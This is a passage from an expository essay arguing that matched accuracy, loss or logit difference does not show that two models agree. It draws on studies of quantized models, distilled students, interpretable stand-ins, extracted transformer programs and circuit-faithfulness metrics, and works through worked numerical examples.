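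For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. The 4-bit BnB version changed 5.0 percent of the original's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the third expected by chance, presumably because the correct option was often the model's second choice. Of all answers, 3.2 percent went from right to wrong and 2.4 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

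Whether flips matter depends on how the model will be used. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the test, and they describe flips as a warning rather than proof of harm. But when they had GPT-4 grade answers to open-ended questions on a ten-point scale, the same 4-bit model scored 7.0 and the original scored 7.4. Some compressed versions of smaller models scored higher than their originals, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading.

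Later studies have found the same pattern in newer models. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4-bit quantization barely changed a model's accuracy on questions about images but flipped 265 of 9,000 answers (about 3 percent).

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) made 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), she gave the copy and the original the same preceding text and compared their predictions. She counted a flip whenever their most likely tokens differed, whether or not either was correct, so her flip rate is a disagreement rate.

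The flip rate is the share of tokens for which compression changes the model's first choice. It closely followed the total variation between the original and compressed models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each possible token. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, so if compression shifts 5 percent of the probability on average, the first choice changes for about 5 percent of tokens. When weights were stored in only 2 bits, 94 to 100 percent of first choices changed.

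Some answers change for reasons other than compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who found that answers also flip when the same model runs on different software, restarts, or processes inputs in different batches. They attribute only the flips beyond that background level to quantization.

### Training one model to copy another

Compression alters the original model's weights, while knowledge distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a first, the teacher. The student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every label, which carries more information than the teacher's final answer, so one might expect distillation to remove most of the disagreement.

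*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that a student network trained to copy a teacher network often fails to match its predictions. In one experiment, both were ResNet-20 networks classifying CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The student trained only on the teacher's outputs, without the true labels. The teacher was right on 70.5 percent of the test images, and the student agreed with it on about 77 percent. The student could have matched the teacher on every image, because with the same weights it would have given the same answers.

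Two of their other experiments produced pairs with nearly equal accuracy:

| Task | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 14.5% |

Because the IMDB task has only two labels, the rest of the four-cell table can be calculated from the IMDB figures. The student alone was right on 7.2 percent of reviews, the teacher alone on 6.3 percent, and both were wrong on 13.4 percent. The student's higher accuracy came entirely from reviews on which it disagreed with the teacher.

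Part of the agreement between a student model and its teacher comes from both being accurate rather than from copying. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three models trained separately, with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 percent. The first and third can agree on at most 60 percent of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70 percent, because the second is right more often than the first.

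They therefore added a control, using image networks on CIFAR-100 with single networks and groups of networks as teachers. They trained another student in the same way but from a different teacher, and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own student did. Much of a student's agreement with its teacher may thus be agreement that any competent model trained in a similar way would show.

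Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause of the low agreement. The student's size could not be the main cause, since agreement was low even when the student and teacher had the same design. Making the student deeper than the networks in the teacher raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

The student may also have disagreed with the teacher because it was trained on too few of the teacher's predictions, or the wrong ones. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best way of varying the training images produced 86 percent agreement on the test set, compared with 84.5 percent for ordinary cropping and mirroring. Training the student on images that the teacher had not trained on also helped slightly, but agreement never rose much above 85 percent.

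The main obstacle was optimization, the process that adjusts a network's weights during training. Even on the images used to train it, the ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher only 79 percent of the time after the standard 300 passes through them, and 83 percent after 5,000 passes. A different training algorithm did worse.

Stanton and colleagues tested whether a student network could closely copy its teacher by starting the student's weights partway between random values and the teacher's final weights. A student that started a quarter of the way there still ended at a different and worse solution, but one that started three eighths of the way reached nearly 100 percent agreement with the teacher on the training images. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not help. Agreement on the test images was 77.1 percent, compared with 77.2 percent from a random start.

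Adding more training images gives the student more information about the teacher but also makes the teacher's answers harder to fit. When the images were altered most heavily, agreement between two networks of the same design fell to 60 percent on the training set.

Copying did work in an easier case. Using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Stanton and colleagues weakened the teacher by training it on only 200 images, which left it about 85 percent accurate. The student was an identical small network, trained on the teacher's answers to the full 60,000 MNIST images and up to 698,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the two agreed on more than 99 percent of test images, so the student had copied nearly all the teacher's mistakes. Two models with that accuracy could disagree on 30 percent. Training on another network's outputs can therefore produce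 high agreement, but doesn't guarantee it.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies distillation in language models, with students of up to 7 billion parameters. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a student with half a billion parameters agreed with its teacher on 73.7 percent of answers before distillation and 84.7 percent afterwards. The student's accuracy also rose, from 76.2 percent to between 86.2 and 91.2 percent depending on the method, so the increase in agreement may reflect more correct answers rather than closer copying of the teacher.

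The teacher was right on 96.2 percent of the problems, so by the triangle inequality, the student's agreement with it can differ from the student's own accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points. The improvement in accuracy could account for the whole rise in agreement. The different-teacher control addresses this problem.

Ramesh and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.63 between student performance and agreement on MultiArith. "Performance" here presumably means the gain in accuracy from distillation, as elsewhere in their analysis, because final accuracy and agreement must rise and fall together when the teacher is nearly always right. They found no significant correlation on four of the six arithmetic tasks or on any of the eight commonsense tasks. A large gain in accuracy therefore did not show that the student had come to agree with its teacher.

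### Why errors overlap

The pairs with enough published figures can be compared on a common scale. As before, a flip is an input that exactly one of the two models gets right.

| Pair | Accuracies | Flips | Most flips possible | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 model and its 4-bit copy, PIQA | 77.2%, 77.2% | 6.1% | 45.6% | 0.83 |
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, line drawings | 24%, 20% | 7% | 44% | 0.79 |
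| CORnet-S and ResNet-50, cue-conflict images | 18%, 18% | 8.5% | 36% | 0.71 |
| Baseline and competing model, COMPAS | 67.3%, 66.4% | 16.8% | 66.3% | 0.62 |
| Teacher and student, IMDB | 79.4%, 80.4% | 13.5% | 40.3% | 0.58 |
| Craven and Shavlik's network and tree | 90.6%, 87.6% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 0.27 |

Every κ in the table is positive, so all six pairs share more errors than expected by chance. The most general reason is that some inputs are hard for almost any model, such as a blurred photograph or a question with a misleading option. This raises κ even if the models have nothing else in common. In the earlier example in which only a fifth of the inputs are hard, two models drawn at random have an expected κ of about 0.44, although they fail independently on any given hard input. Geirhos and colleagues read a positive κ as a sign of similar strategies, but differences in difficulty between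 inputs can also produce one.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose two models are each truly right on 95 percent of a two-label test and their errors are independent. They disagree on 9.5 percent of inputs, and κ is 0. If 3 percent of the test's labels, chosen at random, are wrong, the models still disagree on 9.5 percent of inputs, but their measured accuracy drops to 92.3 percent. Independent errors at that accuracy would produce 14.2 percent disagreement, so κ rises to 0.33. This happens because both models give the correct answer on most of the mislabelled inputs, and both are scored as wrong.

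Language models often make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or an architecture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares 349 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 8 points higher for pairs with the same underlying architecture.

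More accurate models also chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One plausible reason is that strong models get the easy questions right, so the questions they still miss are mainly those with tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys.

Chance in training, such as a network's random starting weights, reduces agreement. In the ResNet-20 experiment, giving the student the same starting weights as the teacher did not raise agreement, but starting it close to the teacher's finished weights did.

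Differences in architecture also tend to reduce overlap, but less than one might expect. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks from the same design family were more consistent with each other on average, yet the most consistent pair came from different families. All of these networks had trained on ImageNet, and training data can matter a great deal. Geirhos and colleagues also examined networks trained to varying degrees on images with altered textures. The network that relied most on shape had a κ of 0.20 with people on cue-conflict images, compared with 0.07 for the network that relied least on shape.

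Craven and Shavlik's network and decision tree have the lowest κ in the table and also differ most in design. This is only one pair on one task, but Craven and Shavlik's algorithm built the tree specifically to reproduce the network's answers.

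## What does matched accuracy show about an interpretable stand-in?

If a stand-in and its original both have accuracy a, they must agree on at least a fraction 2a − 1 of the tested inputs. If each is right on 94 percent of inputs, they agree on at least 88 percent. But this guaranteed agreement is all on inputs that both models get right. The stand-in may repeat none of the original's mistakes, which are often what people most want to understand.

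### The inference from accuracy

People who study a readable model in place of a neural network often rely on an argument like this:

1. The stand-in is readable, so we can see how it reaches its answers.
2. The stand-in is as accurate as the original on the same test set.
3. Therefore, what we read in the stand-in also holds for the original.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. It also requires that the two models give the same answers, which the spam filters did not do, and that they reach those answers in the same way. A rule list and a network might both refuse a loan, the rule list because the applicant's income is too low and the network because of their debts.

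Equal accuracy does not show that two classifiers work the same way. A doctor and a network might each diagnose 94 percent of X-rays correctly, but we would not use the doctor's notes to explain how the network works. Equal accuracy is no better as evidence when a readable model takes the doctor's place, even though the inference looks more plausible then, especially if someone built the model from the network. The way the model was built may be better evidence.

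However, a large gap between the two models' accuracies does count against a stand-in, because it proves that they often disagree, even though a small gap doesn't prove that they agree.

### Published examples

*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) contains both the sound and the unsound use of accuracy. Grad-ECLIP is a method for explaining CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. It highlights the parts of the image and caption that contribute most to the score. It does this by simplifying some of CLIP's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, and then explaining the simplified model.

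Cui and Fan show that the simplified model performs much worse than CLIP. In an example with two images and two captions, CLIP gives the correct pairs scores of 29 and 35 and the incorrect pairs 14 and 16. The simplified model gives its highest score, 22.5, to an incorrect pair, so it matches the second image to the wrong caption. This difference in behavior is a good reason not to present an explanation of one model as an explanation of the other.

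Cui and Fan then contrast Grad-ECLIP with four methods that build a simpler model by retraining: LIME, TreeView, CAM and model extraction. They write that retraining makes the simpler model's performance similar enough to the original's, "thereby guaranteeing fidelity". But similar performance does not guarantee agreement, and they give no agreement rates for these methods. They warn that a stand-in with similar performance can mislead if it reasons differently, and they recommend leaving the original's structure unchanged where possible. Different answers are a more basic problem than different reasoning, and are easier to check.

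"Performance" may also mean either agreement with the original model or accuracy on true labels. LIME fits a simple model to the original's outputs for inputs near a chosen one, so a good fit is a form of agreement. CAM may require developers to change an image network's final layers and retrain it on true labels. The new network may be as accurate as the old one and still disagree with it on many images.

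Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that these models are also judged mainly by accuracy. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps most of a trained image network but replaces its final classifier with two readable steps. To identify a bird, the first step scores concepts such as "yellow belly" or "black crown", and the second uses only those scores to name the species. Developers rarely have concept labels for their own images, so they either learn the concepts from another dataset or use a second AI model to label the images. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that high accuracy can hide bad concept scores, because even meaningless random concepts can produce high accuracy.

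Schmalwasser and colleagues call the first step, which scores concepts, faithful if its scores match the concepts in the image. This differs from both accuracy and agreement with the original network. A model could recognise yellow bellies perfectly and still name a different species from the original network in many photographs. Their proposed measures test only the concepts, so they would not reveal such disagreement either.

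Matched accuracy sometimes accompanies a much better argument for agreement. In *TTE-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) convert trained medical image networks into models that show which parts of an image support a diagnosis. They report that the conversion preserves performance, with an accuracy of 89.9 percent at detecting diabetic eye disease and 95.3 percent at detecting pneumonia. They don't report an agreement rate. The accuracies alone guarantee only that the converted networks agree with the originals on at least 79.8 and 90.6 percent of images, respectively.

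But the conversion itself implies that they agree on practically every image. The original network computes a list of features, f, for each of n locations in the image, averages the features over all locations, and multiplies the averages by a set of weights, w. The converted network multiplies by the same weights at each location first and averages afterwards. The order makes no difference to the result:

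w · (f₁ + … + fₙ)/n = (w · f₁ + … + w · fₙ)/n

Apart from rounding, the two networks therefore give every diagnosis the same score. The terms on the right also show how much each location contributes to that score. This equation, rather than the accuracy figures, shows whether the converted network agrees with the original.

### What the guarantee covers

Two models with accuracy a can disagree on at most 2(1 − a) of inputs, so they must agree on at least

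1 − 2(1 − a) = 2a − 1

If their accuracies differ, the guaranteed agreement is a₁ + a₂ − 1.

| Accuracy of both models | Guaranteed agreement |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 67% | 34% |

The guaranteed minimum agreement between two equally accurate classifiers is high when their accuracy is near 100 percent, but it falls by two percentage points for each point of accuracy lost. At 75 percent accuracy, the minimum is 50 percent, which is how often a coin toss would agree with any two-label classifier on average. Real pairs usually agree more often than the minimum.

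If two models each have accuracy a of at least one half, they must agree on at least 2a − 1 of inputs, which is also the smallest possible share that both get right. Agreement falls to this minimum when the models never make a mistake on the same input, so every answer they share is correct. Matched accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the stand-in reproduces any of the original's mistakes. It only guarantees agreement on inputs the original gets right, where anyone with the true labels already knows its answer.

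The guarantee also applies only to the inputs in the test set and, approximately, to new inputs of the same kind. An experiment by Eshbaugh on California house prices shows how much a comparison of performance can depend on the inputs. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on data from the middle 80 percent of the income range, and trained a linear model to imitate the network. The R² between the two models' predictions was about 0.65 in this middle range and about the same in the top tenth of incomes, but it fell to 0.29 in the bottom tenth.

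Eshbaugh compared the models' accuracy using root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake. The linear model's error was much larger than the network's in the middle range (0.72 compared with 0.52) but slightly smaller in the top tenth (0.84 compared with 0.93). Yet the linear model imitated the network equally well in both groups. A test set with about 60 percent of its homes from the top tenth and the rest from the middle range would have given the two models equal errors. Someone who saw only that result might have taken it as a sign that the linear model was a good copy of the network.

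### An audit of 10,000 cases

Suppose a benefits office uses a neural network to approve or refuse claims. An auditor can't read the network, so she studies an equally accurate list of rules instead. She has 10,000 old claims with known correct decisions. The network and the rules each get 94 percent of them right, so each makes 600 mistakes, 200 of them on the same claims.

| | Rules right | Rules wrong |
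|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | 9,000 | 400 |
| **Network wrong** | 400 | 200 |

The rules and the network make the same decision on 9,200 claims, so their agreement rate is 92 percent. This is higher than the guaranteed 88 percent, and most people would probably consider it good. But the rules match the network on 96 percent of the claims it gets right and only 33 percent of the claims it gets wrong.

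The auditor wants to know what kinds of claims the network gets wrong. If she looks for patterns in the rules' 600 mistakes, 400 of them will be claims the network decided correctly, and she will miss 400 claims the network got wrong. If the rules often wrongly refuse claims from self-employed people, she may report this as a fault in the network. But the network may decide those claims correctly and make most of its mistakes on claims from students.

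With two labels and equal accuracy, the share of the original's mistakes that the stand-in repeats is 1 − D/2e, where D is the disagreement rate and e is the error rate of each model. At 94 percent accuracy, this gives:

| Agreement | Original's mistakes repeated, out of 600 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 0 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 92% | 200 |
| 94% | 300 |
| 97% | 450 |
| 99% | 550 |
| 100% | 600 |

Even with 90 percent agreement, the stand-in repeats only one in six of the original's mistakes. An auditor who wants the stand-in to repeat nine tenths of them would need 98.8 percent agreement.

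The 200 shared mistakes are enough to make the example fair, since only about 36 would coincide if the two sets of mistakes were independent. The example's error consistency (κ) is 0.29, slightly higher than the 0.27 for Craven and Shavlik's network and decision tree on the promoter task.

The disagreements can also fall mostly or entirely on one group of people. Suppose 600 of the claims come from students. The network might get all 600 wrong and every other claim right, while the rules get all the students' claims right and make 600 mistakes on other people's claims. Both would be 94 percent accurate, but they would disagree on every student's claim. The auditor would read rules that decide students' claims correctly and conclude that the network does too.

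The network and the rules could also disagree on every student in a somewhat larger group. In a group of 1,200, the network could be wrong on one half and the rules on the other. Matched accuracy guarantees some agreement within a group only if the group makes up more than 12 percent of the claims, which is twice the error rate. In a group of 3,000, it guarantees agreement on at least 60 percent.

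These are extreme cases, but in Marx and colleagues' data on rearrest for violent crime, conflicting predictions affected African Americans about twice as often as white people.

### Studies that measure agreement

Researchers can run both models on the same inputs and count matching answers instead of relying on this guarantee. Craven and Shavlik did so in the 1990s on four tasks: recognising promoters in DNA, diagnosing heart disease, finding stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The table shows their figures, the minimum agreement guaranteed by the accuracies alone, and the share of the network's mistakes that the tree repeated. That share can be calculated because each task has two labels.

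| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Guaranteed agreement | Measured agreement | Network's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 66.3% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 78.2% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 83% |

In all four tasks, the tree was 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the network, but the four trees were not equally good copies. The tree repeated 90 percent of the network's mistakes in one task and only 40 percent in another. The heart disease tree was the best guide to its network's mistakes, although its guaranteed agreement was the lowest of the four.

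Craven and Shavlik's algorithm aims directly at agreement. It uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each test in the tree. If too few training examples reach a branch, it generates more and labels them with the network. It first extends the branch with the greatest expected gain in agreement, estimated as the share of inputs that reach the branch times the disagreement rate there. It stops at 15 tests to keep the tree readable. The algorithm still left 14 percent disagreement on promoters, so agreement needs to be measured directly even for a stand-in built to achieve it.

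Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, also make the two comparisons separately. They test methods that describe how each input feature affects a model's predictions. One such method, the partial dependence plot, shows the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. Selbæk and Hammer add up the effects of all the features to produce a new prediction. They then calculate R² on unseen data, both against the true outcomes, to measure how much of the task the explanation captures, and against the original model's predictions, to measure how much of the model it captures. They fit only the new prediction's overall level, so a good score comes from the explanation itself and not from further learning.

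#### Programs extracted from transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, into readable programs. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to what a transformer can compute. The method first translates the transformer's weights into a very long program that behaves the same way, provided one kind of layer can be simplified without changing the results. It then removes every part that makes little difference to the output. For one model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced a program of more than 16 million lines to three.

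Huang and colleagues report the transformer's accuracy separately from its agreement with the program, which they call "match accuracy". For tasks with a sequence of answers, the whole sequence must match. They count an extraction as successful if match accuracy is at least 90 percent, a threshold they say they chose by common sense, and they call such a program "causally faithful". They use causal experiments to help choose which parts of the program to remove, but the 90 percent criterion measures only agreement.

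They trained the transformers on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, they found models that worked on the longer inputs, and they could extract programs from these models. For the other three tasks, no model worked on the longer inputs and no extraction succeeded. They also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Models for 14 of these languages worked on the longer inputs, and extraction succeeded for nine.

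A program that always gives the correct answer matches a model exactly as often as the model is right. Huang and colleagues' successful models are right on at least 90 percent of even the longest inputs, so a textbook solution to the task would pass the 90 percent threshold for matching the model without anyone examining the model. The stronger evidence that the extracted program describes the transformer is that Huang and colleagues derived it from the transformer's weights.

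A stand-in that is always correct disagrees with a model on every input the model gets wrong. One transformer trained to reverse strings was right on all test inputs of up to 50 symbols and on none with more than 100. A correct string-reversal program would agree with it on all the short inputs and on none of the longest ones. Comparing the two only on short inputs would show equal accuracy, and even full agreement, but would not explain why the transformer fails on longer strings.

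Huang and colleagues studied six models that were at least 99.4 percent accurate on short inputs but did badly on long ones. When they required programs to match the models only on short inputs, they could extract programs from three of the six. Those programs did not match the models on longer inputs, so they could not explain the models' failures there. The researchers could not extract programs from the other three models even for short inputs, despite the models' near-perfect accuracy on them.

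#### A replacement model for a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic measured agreement for a much larger stand-in, built from an 18-layer language model. Some of the model's layers, called multi-layer perceptrons, are hard to interpret. The researchers trained a substitute to reproduce these layers' outputs using up to 10 million "features", with only a few active at a time. Many of the features correspond to ideas that people can recognise. The researchers left the rest of the model unchanged. They call the result a replacement model, though its purpose is to explain the original.

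They then gave both models the beginning of a text and checked whether the models predicted the same next token. The largest replacement model matched the original on 50 percent of the prompts. Larger replacement models matched more often than smaller ones. Small errors in one layer could add up in later layers.

The choice of prompts limits what this figure can show, because it makes the replacement model's agreement rate equal to its accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts for which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, a limit they set to exclude predictions that were too easy. Since the original is always right on these prompts, the replacement model agrees with it if and only if the replacement model is also right.

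The test included no prompts that the original model gets wrong, so the 50 percent figure can't show whether the replacement model would repeat any of the original's mistakes. It also doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text. Agreement might be higher if the test included easy predictions, and adding prompts that the original gets wrong could raise or lower it. A researcher who wants to use the replacement model to explain why the original states a falsehood would need to test it on prompts where the original does so.

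To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly. They warn that the replacement may still work differently from the original, so they check their explanations by changing features and observing the effects.

### When the simple model replaces the original

As Bewley argued, accuracy is a suitable test if the simple model will replace the original. Rudin (2018) argues for such a replacement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, saying that courts, hospitals and others who make important decisions should use a readable model from the start instead of building a second model to explain one that nobody can read.

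Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. According to Rudin, the list is as accurate as COMPAS.

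If a court replaces COMPAS with the equally accurate rule list, the predictions will be wrong no more often than before. Nobody has to infer anything about COMPAS, because the rules that produce the new predictions are their true explanation.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these led to much larger gains. Rudin reports that she has never encountered an important decision that required an unreadable model.

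Overall accuracy is an incomplete test even of whether one classifier can replace another. If the benefits office in the audit example replaced its network with the rules, 800 people would get a different decision. Half of the changes would correct a mistake and half would introduce one, so the total number of mistakes would stay the same. But the office might reasonably care who the new mistakes affected, and whether they were wrongful refusals or wrongful payments.

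Rudin's argument does not support using the rule list to explain COMPAS. If both are right about two thirds of the time, as Marx and colleagues' classifiers were on the COMPAS data, equal accuracy guarantees agreement on only about a third of people. Someone whom COMPAS rated as high-risk might ask why and find that the rule list predicts no arrest. An auditor who read only the list's three rules about age, sex and prior offences would also miss some of COMPAS's faults. For example, Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1 percent of the answers COMPAS needs, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error.

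Rudin holds explanations to a stricter standard than accuracy and considers even 90 percent agreement with the original model inadequate. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, she argues, people can't trust the explanations or the original model. In *Don't debug your black box, replace it* (2019), she adds that such explanations can confuse people more than the black box alone would.

Rudin's conclusion seems too strong for individual cases. Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a particular person and discard the explanation if they don't. But matched accuracy can't replace this direct comparison of their answers. Even when the answers match, the reasons may differ, as she also emphasises.

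A readable model can replace the original only where it performs well enough. The original model got every test prompt right, but Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model failed on half of them, so it would be a poor substitute.

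## Do matched averages of loss or logit difference show more?

Average loss and average logit difference reflect how confident a model is, which accuracy ignores, but matched averages still do not show that two language models agree. One model can do better than the other on some inputs and worse on others, and these differences can cancel out in the average. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the two models' predictions on each input before averaging.

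### Loss and logit difference

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Its cross-entropy loss on a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61.

The logit difference is the correct token's logit minus the logit of one particular wrong token. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the correct token's probability to the wrong token's, so it is positive when the correct token is more probable and zero when the two are equally probable.

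Researchers often use average loss to judge sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes the numbers inside one layer of a model using a few active features, then rebuilds the numbers from that description. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines its "loss recovered" as

1 − (L_rebuilt − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

The three L terms are the language model's average loss with the rebuilt numbers, with the original numbers, and with zeros in their place. The score is 100 percent if the rebuilt numbers leave the average loss unchanged and 0 percent if they are no better than zeros.

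Replacing a layer with zeros can do so much damage that almost any other replacement looks good. If zeroing the layer raised the loss from 3 nats to 10, an autoencoder that raised it to 3.14 would score 98 percent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a score of 98.2 percent for an autoencoder with 16 million features, but its preferred measure is the computing power needed to train a language model with the same loss. That measure is easier to interpret, but it still depends on an average.

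### How the averages cancel

Suppose two models each choose between two labels on two inputs.

| | First model's probability for the true label | First model's loss | Second model's probability for the true label | Second model's loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Input 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.40 | | 0.40 | 0.44 |

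The two models have the same average loss and the same average logit difference, 1.10, although each is confident on the input where the other gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If that probability were 0.49 for both models, their averages would still match, but each model would be wrong on one input and they would give different labels on both.

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the first model to the second. For one input, it is

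KL = Σ P(t) × ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the first and second models give to label t, and the sum covers all labels. For input 1, this is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. KL divergence is zero if the models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, so a difference on one input can't cancel a difference on another.

KL divergence relates to loss much as the agreement rate relates to accuracy. It is how much higher the second model's expected loss would be than the first's if the correct label were sampled from the first model's probabilities.

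Two models with equal average losses can have an arbitrarily large mean KL divergence, because KL divergence has no maximum even for a single input. By comparison, equal accuracy limits disagreement to 2(1 − a). Suppose the first model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on both of two inputs, while the second gives it 0.999999 on one and 0.81 on the other. Both average losses are 0.105 nats, but the mean KL divergence is 0.54. Adding six more nines to 0.999999 hardly changes the second model's loss but raises the mean KL divergence to 1.23, and further nines raise it without limit.

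With more than two labels, two models can have the same loss on every input and still assign different probabilities to the incorrect labels. Both might give the correct label, "Mary", a probability of 0.5, while one gives most of the remainder to "the" and the other gives most of it to "them".

A low average loss limits how often the models' first choices differ. If a model's first choice is wrong, the true label has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss on that input is at least 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. If two models each have an average loss of 0.15, each can be wrong on up to 22 percent of inputs, and they can disagree on up to 43 percent. At an average loss of 0.40, this reasoning gives no limit.

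Two models can have the same average logit difference and still disagree on most prompts, because one large positive value can outweigh many negative ones. A model with a logit difference of 1.1 on each of ten prompts favours the correct token every time. A model with a difference of 20 on one prompt and −1 on the other nine has the same average but favours the wrong token on those nine.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

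A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers claim carries out a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates. The full model favoured the correct name over the other 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

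Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. In their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit on its own, they replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over similar sentences that mention three different names. This method, called mean ablation, removes information about which name appears twice but keeps what the sentences have in common. They then compared the average logit difference of the full model, F(M), with that of the circuit, F(C):

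|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

This gap is 13 percent of 3.56, so they concluded that the circuit achieves 87 percent of the model's performance. They call the measure "faithfulness", but it compares only the average scores of the circuit and the model. A circuit that scored 2 higher than the model on half of the prompts and 2 lower on the other half would have a gap of zero.

Wang and colleagues also compared circuits with the model after removing the same heads from both. A simpler circuit without some of the 26 heads had a faithfulness score comparable to the full circuit's. But after these removals, the model often did much better than the simpler circuit, so that circuit had left out parts that the model could use. The full circuit passed most of these tests, but a search for the most damaging set of heads to remove produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model.

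### Scores on individual prompts

The 87 percent figure also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so dividing one by the other gives 100 percent. But the circuit recovers 75 percent of the model's logit difference on one prompt and 200 percent on the other, which averages 137.5 percent. For the indirect-object circuit, averaging each prompt's percentage also gave a substantially higher figure than dividing the averages.

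The individual percentages varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The most extreme percentages can overstate the gap between a circuit and the model. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.51, the circuit recovers 5,100 percent of it, but the gap is only half a unit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined circuits for three tasks, including indirect object identification. They found that the worst relative scores usually occurred where the model had almost no preference, while the absolute gap tended to be larger where the model had a strong preference. This is a good reason to distrust the percentages, and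 averaging them does not make them more reliable.

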